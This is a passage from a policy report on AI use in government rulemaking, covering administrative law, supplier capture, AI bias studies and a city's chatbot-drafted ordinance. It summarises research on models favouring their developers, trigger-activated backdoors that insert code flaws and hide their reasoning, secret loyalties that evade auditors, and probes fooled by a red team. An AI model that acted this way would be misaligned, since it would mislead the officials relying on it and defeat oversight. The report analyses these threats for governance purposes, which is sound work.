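Caputo hopes that courts will eventually be able to use such methods to tell whether a model was inventing a pretext or really did consider an alternative that a member of the public had proposed. The model's internal activity might show this, and courts have never had such evidence about human experts. Judges could leave the data to qualified people and check that they had done the analysis, much as judges now check that an agency did the appropriate science.

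Caputo acknowledges that current techniques give only limited insight into large models and that experts disagree about when the resulting interpretations are meaningful. In UK AISI's experiment on deliberate underperformance, the red team also made probes of internal activity give false alarms. An agency that uses a commercial model through an ordinary subscription cannot inspect the model's internals.

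Even a perfect reading of the model would not explain what the people using it did. If an official asked for ten recommendations and kept the one that suited the minister, the model's internal activity would explain why it produced all ten, but not why the official chose that one.

Caputo recommends comparing an explanation with the system's behaviour in similar cases, which is simpler and requires no access to the internals. If a model's explanation attributes its verdict on a company's safety report to the evidence alone, staff can change the company's name and run the request again several times. If the verdict changes consistently, the explanation was incomplete. This works only if the agency has kept the exact prompt and can still use the same version of the model.

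### What US law requires agencies to explain

American courts rarely know enough to decide whether a technical rule is correct, so they examine the agency's reasons instead. Under the *Chenery* decisions, two Supreme Court rulings from the 1940s, a court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency's lawyers cannot defend a badly explained rule with a better argument once someone sues. Caputo writes that agencies must give their true reasons, not plausible justifications made up afterwards.

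The Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision of 1983 sets out what those reasons must show. The Court held that the government acted arbitrarily when it scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars without considering whether to require airbags alone. As Ascher and Lewis summarize the decision in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise or an honest difference of opinion. Lawyers call this "hard look" review because the court asks whether the agency looked hard at the problem, not whether the judges would have chosen the same rule.

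A language model can cause any of these errors, for instance by inventing evidence or losing track of a long record. Ascher and Lewis also argue that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the results. Courts already require similar explanations when agencies use mathematical models. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional, but the analogy with mathematical models is strong where the language model's output is part of the agency's evidence, and weaker where staff used it only to tidy their prose.

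None of these duties applies to a company that sets risk thresholds in its own safety policy. The company can publish reasons, but no court will use these rules to check whether they are the real ones.

### Choosing first and finding reasons later

The hardest case for the law is when officials use a model to justify a decision they have already made. Suppose the head of an AI agency privately promises some developers an exemption from a testing rule. Staff then ask a language model for the strongest justification it can find in the agency's files. It writes 60 pages on compliance costs for small firms, answers the public's main objections and explains why a narrower exemption would not work.

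The exemption could well survive in court. The agency published its grounds when it acted, so it appears to satisfy *Chenery*. The document discusses the evidence and the alternatives, so it also looks adequate under *State Farm*. But compliance costs had nothing to do with the decision. The model's chain of thought might even be entirely faithful, since the model did search the files for arguments about costs. The agency's claim that those arguments led to the exemption is still false.

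Courts can reject a reason as contrived. The Supreme Court did so in 2019, after the Commerce Department claimed it wanted a citizenship question in the census to help enforce voting-rights law. The judges could see from internal documents that the department had wanted the question first and looked for a reason later. Ascher and Lewis think an agency that merely approves a model's work risks a similar finding. For the exemption, the most revealing document would be the prompt, if anyone had kept it and the court could see it.

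Human lawyers also write justifications for decisions that their superiors have already made. AI makes it easier to write a convincing one, so passing review becomes weaker evidence that a decision has good reasons behind it. Suppose, for example, that half of an agency's proposals have good reasons behind them, and that human drafters can write a justification that passes review for 90% of the good proposals but only 30% of the bad ones. A proposal that passes is then 75% likely to be good. If a model raises those rates to 99% and 80%, a proposal that passes is only about 55% likely to be good.

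Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, believes that writing also improves the decision. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", because putting the argument into words exposes a flaw in it. *Ghostwriting the Government* (Dooling 2025) argues that officials with a legal duty to reason can breach it by letting someone else write their reasons. Dooling's *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* applies this to drafts written by lobbyists, contractors or AI, even if officials edit them, because a busy person is tempted to accept a draft's framing.

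That rule is strict. It would prevent an agency from using a model's first draft of its reasons even if staff then spent months testing every argument. A fairer test might be whether the officials would have changed the decision if an argument had failed. But this is hard for anyone else to establish, whereas a ban on outside drafting is at least clear.

Some plans would leave people almost no time to reflect. The US DOGE Service, a cost-cutting unit of the Trump administration, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. Ascher and Lewis report that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds of review per public comment. At that rate, reviewing the 700,000 comments on the fine-particle standard would have taken less than two hours. It is unclear what became of the plan, and Ascher and Lewis accept that such extreme delegation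 may prove unrealistic.

The decision and its reasons may also come from different systems. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how a predictive system could recommend the result that best matches similar past cases, and a generative model could then write reasons for an overworked official to approve. Those reasons could not have produced the recommendation, because the predictive system made it before they were written.

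Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* notes that judges who issued opinions with AI errors could withdraw and correct them, while an agency usually cannot change the reasoning it published with a final rule. A court could therefore strike down a sensible rule because of an AI error that would have taken minutes to fix.

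### When the agency does not say it used AI

Someone who wants to challenge a rule because the agency misused AI must first know that the agency used it. *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) outlines Dooling's argument that outsiders usually won't know, because AI-generated text can pass undetected and agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, which *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) explains as the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth. Unless there is reason for doubt, courts accept an agency's account of its procedure, evidence and reasons. A challenger needs facts to overcome the presumption, but the agency holds those facts and has little reason to release them.

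Agencies publish some information about their AI tools. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether commenters support or oppose a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments. A company can't tell from general statements like these whether a model misread its comment on a particular rule.

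The record of what happened may not be kept either. In August 2026 the National Archives issued guidance under which agencies' use of AI does not automatically create federal records (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they keep no record of their exchanges with AI. The prompt that asked for a justification of the exemption would be far more useful to a court than the 60 pages that came out, though there is a reasonable case against saving everything, since officials also use chatbots to fix grammar.

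Dooling concedes that the public never knew who wrote a regulation. Agencies don't name the staff responsible, and outside interests sometimes supply the wording. But she says this secrecy was tolerable only while people could reasonably assume that the agency controlled the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in her view AI destroys it.

A court can find some errors in an agency's published reasons, such as a contradiction between a rule and its evidence, without knowing who wrote them. But authorship still matters because the law also requires the agency to have considered the matter, and a well-written document used to be decent evidence that somebody had. An essay on Notice & Comment argues that writing is weaker evidence of engagement when text is easy to produce.

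The presumption of regularity can weaken. *Federal Judges Chastise Trump's Justice Department for "Unlawful," "Unethical" and "Unseemly" Conduct* (McSwane, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) reviewed hundreds of cases in which judges criticised federal prosecutors, often because they felt they could no longer trust what the government told them. These cases concern lawyers' conduct in court rather than rulemaking, but judges who have lost trust in one part of the government may demand more evidence from another. Until they do, outsiders will mostly discover careless uses of AI, like the invented references in South Africa, because competent uses leave no trace.

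### Whether AI would make government easier to scrutinise

Even when an agency discloses everything, oversight can be impossible because nobody outside has time to understand the material. This problem is older than AI. Caputo recalls that Justice John Paul Stevens, discussing a technical dispute over air pollution, admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." AI could make the problem worse, since an agency can use a model to add another thousand pages of analysis with little effort.

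Caputo thinks AI could also solve the problem. An agency could publish a chatbot that explains a proposed AI rule to a small developer in terms of the developer's product and links each statement to the underlying document. Another tool could help the developer turn a vague worry into an objection that the agency must answer. A third could group thousands of comments by issue, so that anyone could see which objections the agency had ignored.

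Caputo argues that, in the past, the work of overseeing government grew at least as fast as government's complexity. He expects AI to change this because checking an answer is generally easier than producing it, and because an auditor can reuse the same test across many decisions. He accepts that if the work of auditing turns out to grow in step with the complexity of the models, the proposal will fail and only add another layer of procedure. The claim that checking is easier is more convincing for calculations and citations than for risk thresholds.

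Broughel objects that Caputo's scheme assumes the reasoning an agency displays is the reasoning it used. Caputo calls this danger "scrutability theater", in which agencies use AI to look open while working much as before. If an agency's real reason for a decision were a private promise to developers, its chatbot would still explain the official reason, small firms' compliance costs, to anyone who asked, and cite the right page. Citizens would understand the official justification better but would not learn about the promise.

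Caputo and Broughel are largely discussing different obstacles. Caputo's tools help when the real reasons are in the record but are too long or technical to follow. They help much less when the real reasons are missing, which is Broughel's concern. They could still help a little, because a tool that reads every rule an agency has issued might find that the agency accepted an argument about small firms in one case and rejected it in another. That would give a journalist or a judge grounds to ask questions, though they would still have to check the tool's answers against the documents, since its explanations can be unfaithful too.

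### Human officials hide their reasons too

Caputo points out that people also report their own thinking unreliably. He cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which describes an experiment similar to those with planted hints. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned its position. An official who refuses a company's application may likewise give reasons that are sincere but wrong. Some officials also knowingly conceal their reasons, and others become so attached to a proposal that they don't seriously consider the comments on it. An agency's written record therefore contains its experts' own account of what they did, which may be inaccurate.

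So it would be unfair to reject AI because its explanations are imperfect, and no study has compared models' explanations with those of regulators. Models are easier to examine in one respect. Anyone with access to a model can, in an afternoon, have it decide the same case a hundred times with one fact changed and no memory of the earlier attempts, which is impossible with an official. Caputo suggests that such insight could eventually provide a fuller guarantee of legitimacy than human agencies offer.

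In other ways, officials are easier to examine than models. A lawyer can question them under oath, compare their account with their colleagues' and look for a motive in their emails or finances. An official who lies risks their career, and a junior official who objects to a false justification can refuse to write it or tell a journalist. If a model drafts the justification instead, there is one fewer person who might refuse or tell a journalist.

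## Capture by suppliers, officials and organised interests

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve a particular interest, usually that of the industry it regulates, ahead of the public's. For example, an agency head might privately promise developers an exemption from a testing rule. Delegating work to AI creates new ways to capture a regulator, because someone who can influence the model that advises officials may not need to influence the officials directly.

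### Capture before delegation

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established companies welcome strict rules because the rules keep new competitors out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as industry influence that results in policy against the public interest. This definition also covers rules that are too weak, but not good rules that companies lobbied for. Regulators need to hear from companies, which often know the most about the technology.

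Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer the debate towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over information that the government lacks. These counts don't measure how much these practices changed policy. Industry was certainly trying to influence it, since the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023 and industry organisations hired 85% of them.

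All of these methods depend on reaching people, through a meeting, a professor's paper or a seat on a standards committee. Wei and colleagues recommended that governments protect themselves by building their own technical capacity, including public AI infrastructure. An agency can also add capacity by subscribing to a commercial model, but it would be getting that capacity from the industry it regulates.

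### Buying the tool from the regulated company

The US government now buys AI in bulk from the leading developers. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, began signing OneGov agreements. GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could get Claude at the same price for up to a year.

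These prices had a sensible purpose. GSA explains that agencies wanted to try new tools before committing to a lengthy purchase, and it estimates that its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and given some 3.5 million federal employees access to AI. But by the time an introductory price expires, staff may have built their work around the tool. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, describes agencies contending with a dependency on promotional pricing. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved to charging for use, which they measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. GSA's *Buy SI*, a web page for federal buyers, listed these terms in late November 2026:

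| Supplier | Price for federal agencies | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% discount on tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 40% discount on tokens | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

If an agency's use stays the same, its bill doubles when a 50% discount ends and rises by two-thirds when a 40% discount ends. Use is also hard to forecast. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner, which says vendors are not open about how they count and bill tokens.

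Such offers have a precedent. After cyberattacks on the government in the early 2020s, technology companies provided "free" upgrades, which Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, presents as a warning that such offers are never really free. Dudley also notes that the supposedly independent assessors who verify cloud providers' security claims for the government are paid by those providers. A regulator that used an assessor paid by the supplier to vet its AI tools would depend on that supplier for both the tools and the checks on them.

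Dependence on a supplier becomes capture only if it makes a rule worse. Suppose an AI agency is considering a testing requirement that would cost its supplier $50 million a year, while the supplier's discount is up for renewal. Officials know that losing the discount would raise the agency's costs, so they may feel pressure to weaken the requirement even if the supplier makes no threat. Competition reduces this pressure because the agency could switch to another company in the table, but it helps less when all of the companies oppose the same rule.

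Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more independence. An agency with its own copy can keep using the same version for years, and the developer cannot withdraw it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a similar point about avoiding lock-in in a July 2026 letter. Nvidia warns that GSA's proposed contract clause would exclude such models from government work, because it would impose duties on publishers who have no relationship with the government and could not fulfil them. Nvidia may be right, but it has a commercial interest in the answer, as do most of the companies advising GSA on how to buy AI.

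### Control after the sale

A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can change it or cut off access. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that centred on this possibility. Anthropic refused to back down over its concern that its products could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk.

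Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a designation under a different rule. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered part of the contract.

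The court did not find that Anthropic had done so, and a company may have good reasons to refuse some uses of its product. But an AI regulator that relies on a model its supplier can alter has the same weakness as the Pentagon. Even routine updates cause problems. GSA's 2025 agreement promised agencies continuous access to Anthropic's newest models, which is useful, but an agency that tests a model for bias in March may be drafting with a different one in June.

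### Models that favour their developers

A supplier's model could also give advice slanted in the supplier's favour. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested 21 models from seven companies for this bias. They collected 206 news stories that each reflected badly on one of the companies and asked the models about them in 25 ways, such as whether an article was correct or what it showed about the chief executive. AI judges rated how favourable each answer was. The analysis measured any extra leniency towards a model's own developer, after adjusting for how bad each story was and how mild each model was in general.

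On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google did not differ reliably from zero. These effects are modest, since xAI's score equals about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale and OpenAI's about 0.14. At each of the four companies with a measurable bias, the newest model was the least biased, although newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

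One of the most favourable answers came when Finke and Casper showed a DeepSeek model an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, partly because the claim came from a competitor, and added, "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." That position is defensible, and nobody could prove bias from this answer alone, so the researchers needed thousands of answers to find it.

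In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to governance work: summarising research. A user with an interesting job at one AI company had been offered a better-paid but duller job at another, and asked for papers on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The model also tended to describe the paper as a stronger argument for moving when Anthropic had made the offer.

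An official who asked such a model whether outside testing of AI prevents accidents might get a reading list with a similar slant. Checking the citations would not reveal the slant. The model might disclose the problem. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer. The other Claude models leaned the same way but mentioned a possible conflict less than 1% of the time.

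OpenAI's models showed no such bias in the job test, and Google's models leaned slightly against Google. The two studies therefore agree about Anthropic and broadly about Google, but not about OpenAI. Betley and colleagues describe many of the effects as small, and they developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the tests are more likely to expose Claude's faults than other models'.

Labels can also influence a model that grades other models' work. Betley and colleagues gave Claude sets of four answers to mathematical proof questions. A single model had written all of them, but the file attributed them to different models. Claude picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26%. In a similar test on general questions, telling the model to load only the questions and answers eliminated the bias. Hiding labels would not remove a model's preference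 for its own style, which appeared in the medical study.

Nobody knows why some models favour their developers. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might intend this, that it might cause it by accident (for example, by training on its employees' writing), or that the model might develop the tendency by itself. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic says that it doesn't want Claude to privilege the company's interests when helping users, but also that Claude should be quite cautious about causing the company reputational or political harm.

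The model's instructions may also affect this bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred whichever company they were told had made them, even a fictitious one. An agency might reduce the bias by leaving the developer's name out of the instructions, though it would have to test whether this works for policy advice.

These experiments compare a model's treatment of its own developer with its treatment of other developers, so they could all miss a leniency towards AI companies in general that every model shares. That bias matters more for AI governance, because a safety rule usually binds all large developers. A second opinion from a rival's model helps against favouritism towards one company, but not against a bias that both models share.

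### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Someone who wanted to control a model's advice could try to conceal that control better with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that begins only when a particular trigger appears. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing in 2026 for the think tank FAI, describe a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed and led the models to hide their reasoning. A surprisingly small number of tainted training documents can be enough to implant a backdoor.

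A model with a backdoor might normally draft sound rules for testing AI, but when a file mentions a certain developer, leave out the duty to test models that companies use only internally. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because a random sample of requests is unlikely to include a rare trigger.

A secret loyalty is broader because the model advances one actor's interests whenever an opportunity arises, without a fixed trigger. That actor might be a company, one of its executives, a foreign state or a senior official. A model used by an AI agency could rank complaints against a favoured company slightly lower when drafting enforcement priorities, and choose weaker evidence when summarising a case against the company. Banerjee notes that an ordinary political bias is relatively easy to detect because it appears consistently. A secret loyalty would be harder to detect because the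 model would behave normally whenever its favoured actor had nothing at stake.

Dillingham and colleagues report an experiment that tested whether auditors could find something like this, in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams to uncover it. Only teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. The experiment covered one hidden goal in one model, so it doesn't show that questioning always fails. But most outside auditors can only question the model, as can an agency with an ordinary subscription. Bowman did identify Anthropic's saboteur models from their transcripts, but that is less reassuring here because those models made no attempt to hide.

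The evidence for these threats varies a great deal.

| Threat | Where researchers have seen it |
|---|---|
| Bias towards the developer | Commercial models, in answers to researchers' questions |
| Consulting one person's views before answering | At least one model in public use |
| Backdoor | Laboratory models |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Laboratory models |
| Broad secret loyalty, in which the model judges for itself when and how to act | Not yet demonstrated |

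*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is probably Grok, xAI's chatbot, since Finke and Casper's news stories include one about Grok checking Elon Musk's posts before it answered on Israel and Gaza. Outsiders noticed that behaviour, but researchers have trained open-weight models to have secret loyalties that auditors could not detect by questioning the models. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that only narrow secret loyalties have proved feasible so far, and that whether current methods can produce broader ones is an open question.

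None of these works documents a secret loyalty in a model that a government was using. This is only weak evidence that no such loyalties exist because, as Banerjee observes, victims are reluctant to admit that their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to advertise it.

### Loyalty to the executive

Dillingham and colleagues argue that the US government is poorly placed to detect an AI model's secret loyalty to the president or other executive branch officials. The bodies that can test advanced models for such loyalty include the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and the agencies' own testing teams. They have good reason to look for a bias towards a developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one towards the officials they work for, because they all belong to the executive branch.

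The executive also has leverage over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and the Justice Department can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues think officials might not have to ask for a favour. A company that expects faster approval or a better chance at a contract could tilt its model unasked, as firms in other regulated industries learn to anticipate what their regulators want.

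They cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation as a precedent. An appeals court called this unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a more recent example of government leverage over a company, though it concerned the permitted uses of a model rather than a hidden loyalty. It also shows that a company can refuse publicly and go to court.

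The argument is most convincing about incentives. It is weaker if it treats the executive as a single actor, because agencies compete with each other and a new administration would have a strong motive to check whether a model was secretly loyal to its predecessor. The engineers who built in the loyalty would also have to stay silent. But a new administration might discover the loyalty only years after the model had helped to write the rules, and might prefer to redirect it to itself rather than expose it.

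People outside the government can test the commercial versions of these models, as Finke and Casper did for company bias. Dillingham and colleagues encourage this, but researchers without access to the weights would face the same difficulty as the auditors who could only ask questions. The proposed remedy is an evaluator that answers to Congress and has legal authority to test the models the government uses.

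### Flooding the regulator with comments

Companies, trade associations and campaign groups can influence a rule without any access to the model's training by sending the agency more material than it can properly consider. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this information capture. The law does not let the agency simply ignore the material. As Broughel explains, well-resourced parties fill the public record with technical material, which makes it more expensive for everyone else to take part. For example, a small charity would have to find someone to read a 500-page submission on AI testing before it could challenge it.

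AI greatly reduces the time and money needed to write such submissions, and Broughel argues that this destroys useful information. When a detailed comment required a lot of time or legal fees, writing one suggested that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. If anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment in a minute, the agency can no longer infer anything about the sender from its polish.

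Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones pay less for all of them, so owners of good cars stop selling. The same could happen to comments on an AI rule. Suppose 100 firms would each gain $5,000 if the agency took account of what they know, and gathering the evidence costs each firm $2,000. Another 1,000 people would each gain only $50 from an impressive comment, so they don't spend $2,000 to write one. The agency has time to read 100 comments closely, so it reads all the firms' comments.

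Now suppose AI lets the other 1,000 people write equally impressive comments for $5 each. The agency receives 1,100 comments, can't tell which contain real evidence, and reads 100 at random. Each firm's chance of a close reading falls to one in 11, so its expected gain is about $455. That is less than the $2,000 it must spend on evidence, so the firms stop commenting. The agency then gets much less information than before, even though it receives ten times as many comments.

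In 2017, before generative AI was widely available, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Broughel cites a New York Attorney General investigation that concluded nearly 18 million of them were fabricated. This was mainly a problem of volume, and an agency that weighs arguments instead of counting votes can set aside many repetitive comments. But AI could give every false comment its own argument and supporting detail.

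Making comments easier to write also has a benefit that Broughel underrates. The largest regulated firms have long dominated consultation, partly because they could afford the lawyers. A small developer or a patients' group could now use AI to write the kind of detailed response that once required a law firm. Whether the public gains overall depends on whether the agency can still recognise real evidence. Test results that officials can reproduce remain informative even when AI has written the text around them.

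An agency might use AI to sort a large volume of public comments, as some US agencies already do. If the comments concern a rule on AI developers, the agency is then relying on a developer's model to group and summarise objections to that developer's position. Organised interests could also try to influence the model's answers by publishing material for chatbots to find and cite. An official who asks for background on AI testing might then receive a trade association's arguments without seeing who wrote them.

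### Whether small nudges add up

Dillingham and colleagues worry that, because offices across government use the same few models, a developer could gain power through nudges too slight for any user to notice. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's report *AI Integrity*, more than 60% of federal employees now use AI daily. An experiment on the general public suggests such nudges may be less powerful than they sound.

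In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it. The chatbot behaved normally for the first four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the topic naturally. A second group kept the normal chatbot throughout. A third group also kept the normal chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

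Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The uncertainty range for the 1-point estimate is −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a small shift of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

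The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users, because it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of its users never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about economics. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Its users also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

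A slanted model would have many more chances to influence officials who write rules on AI, because they use it to discuss AI policy. In the closest comparison, a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version instructed to present social media favourably moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations more than a balanced version did, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument, although the topics differed.

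However, more exposure to persuasive conversations might not be enough to sway officials. In the main experiment, the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Officials also know more about their subject than most voters know about basic income, and their colleagues can challenge a one-sided argument.

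More importantly, a model can change a rule without changing anyone's mind. If each of ten officials has a 1% chance of switching sides, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them will. But if the model's draft omits the duty to test internal models and nobody notices, the rule is weaker even though all ten officials have kept their opinions. Velez and colleagues measured opinions, so their experiment could not detect this kind of influence. A direct test would compare drafts of the same rule that officials wrote with a slanted model and with a neutral one.

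## Accountability, legitimacy and the loss of human skill

Suppose a language model drafts a law on AI testing and leaves out models that companies use only internally. A senior official signs the draft, the legislature passes it, and an untested internal model later causes an accident. The legislature is formally accountable for the law, and voters can remove its members. But accountability also means explaining the reasons for a law, and the legislators can't explain why this one leaves out internal models, because they didn't know they were making that choice.

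| Who contributed | What they can say | What can happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It can generate an explanation, which may not be the real one | The agency can stop using it |
| The supplier | It sold a general-purpose tool and did not choose the wording | It may lose the contract |
| The official | The draft looked complete | Dismissal or discipline |
| The legislature | It relied on the agency's experts | Defeat at the next election |

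Punishing an AI model would achieve nothing, since, as *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out, nobody can meaningfully put an AI agent on trial or in jail. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, suggest that an organisation can answer for its AI agents much as it answers for its staff. That is a sensible starting point, but they add that a model shared by many agencies could make the same harmful decision in all of them. If 30 state agencies ask the same model to draft a testing law and every draft has the same gap, each legislature sees only a mistake in its own law, and none of them is responsible for the pattern.

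### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest person often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and found that people may hold operators responsible for systems that the operators barely controlled. The term compares an operator who takes the blame, and so protects the technology, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

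The newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also faulted Uber's safety procedures. So the person in the crumple zone may deserve some of the blame, and the injustice is that they carry too much of it.

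An official who signs AI drafts could easily take the public blame for errors they had too little time to catch. Suppose a model produces 60 thirty-page documents a week, and one official has 20 hours to review them. That allows 20 minutes per document, or 40 seconds per page. Even without the tendency to over-trust machines (automation bias), the official would miss errors. A rule that a named person must approve every draft would then not give the public a real check on the AI's work.

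South Africa suspended two officials over its draft AI policy. They fit the description only in part, because they knew ChatGPT had been used and the reviewers did not. But many other people had also approved the document. How much blame a signatory deserves depends on whether that person had the time, information and authority to change the result.

### Kingsland, Georgia

Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, has provided an unusually detailed record of using a chatbot to write laws. Steven Hsieh, reporting for Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, sent his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026, or about 56 a month.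 He used a free account, which usually does not include OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models.

This case is about local lawmaking, though its main ordinance concerns data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. In December 2025 Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no standards for one. He found rules that officials had proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for his city. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute and went on to write and edit most of the ordinance, including its standards for water and noise.

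The council passed it 3–0 in March 2026. Before the vote, one member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work." Nobody had told the council that a chatbot wrote it, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of the investigation.

Kingsland's data centre ordinance had reasonable aims. It kept large data centres on industrial land, generally 500 feet from residential areas, and required cooling systems that recirculate their water (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). But Hampton (2026), in *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'*, notes that the text allowed large data centres in "heavy industrial" zones, which Kingsland's code does not have. The city also had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions.

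Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with a local river conservation group. Later that day, while drafting an email to the group, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". He maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. In May the city published an apology from him for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. The council later rescinded the ordinance (Downing, 2026, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*). In June, DeKalb's own commissioners voted unanimously against what appears to be a later draft of the rules Kingsland had borrowed (Williams, 2026, *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate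 data centers*).

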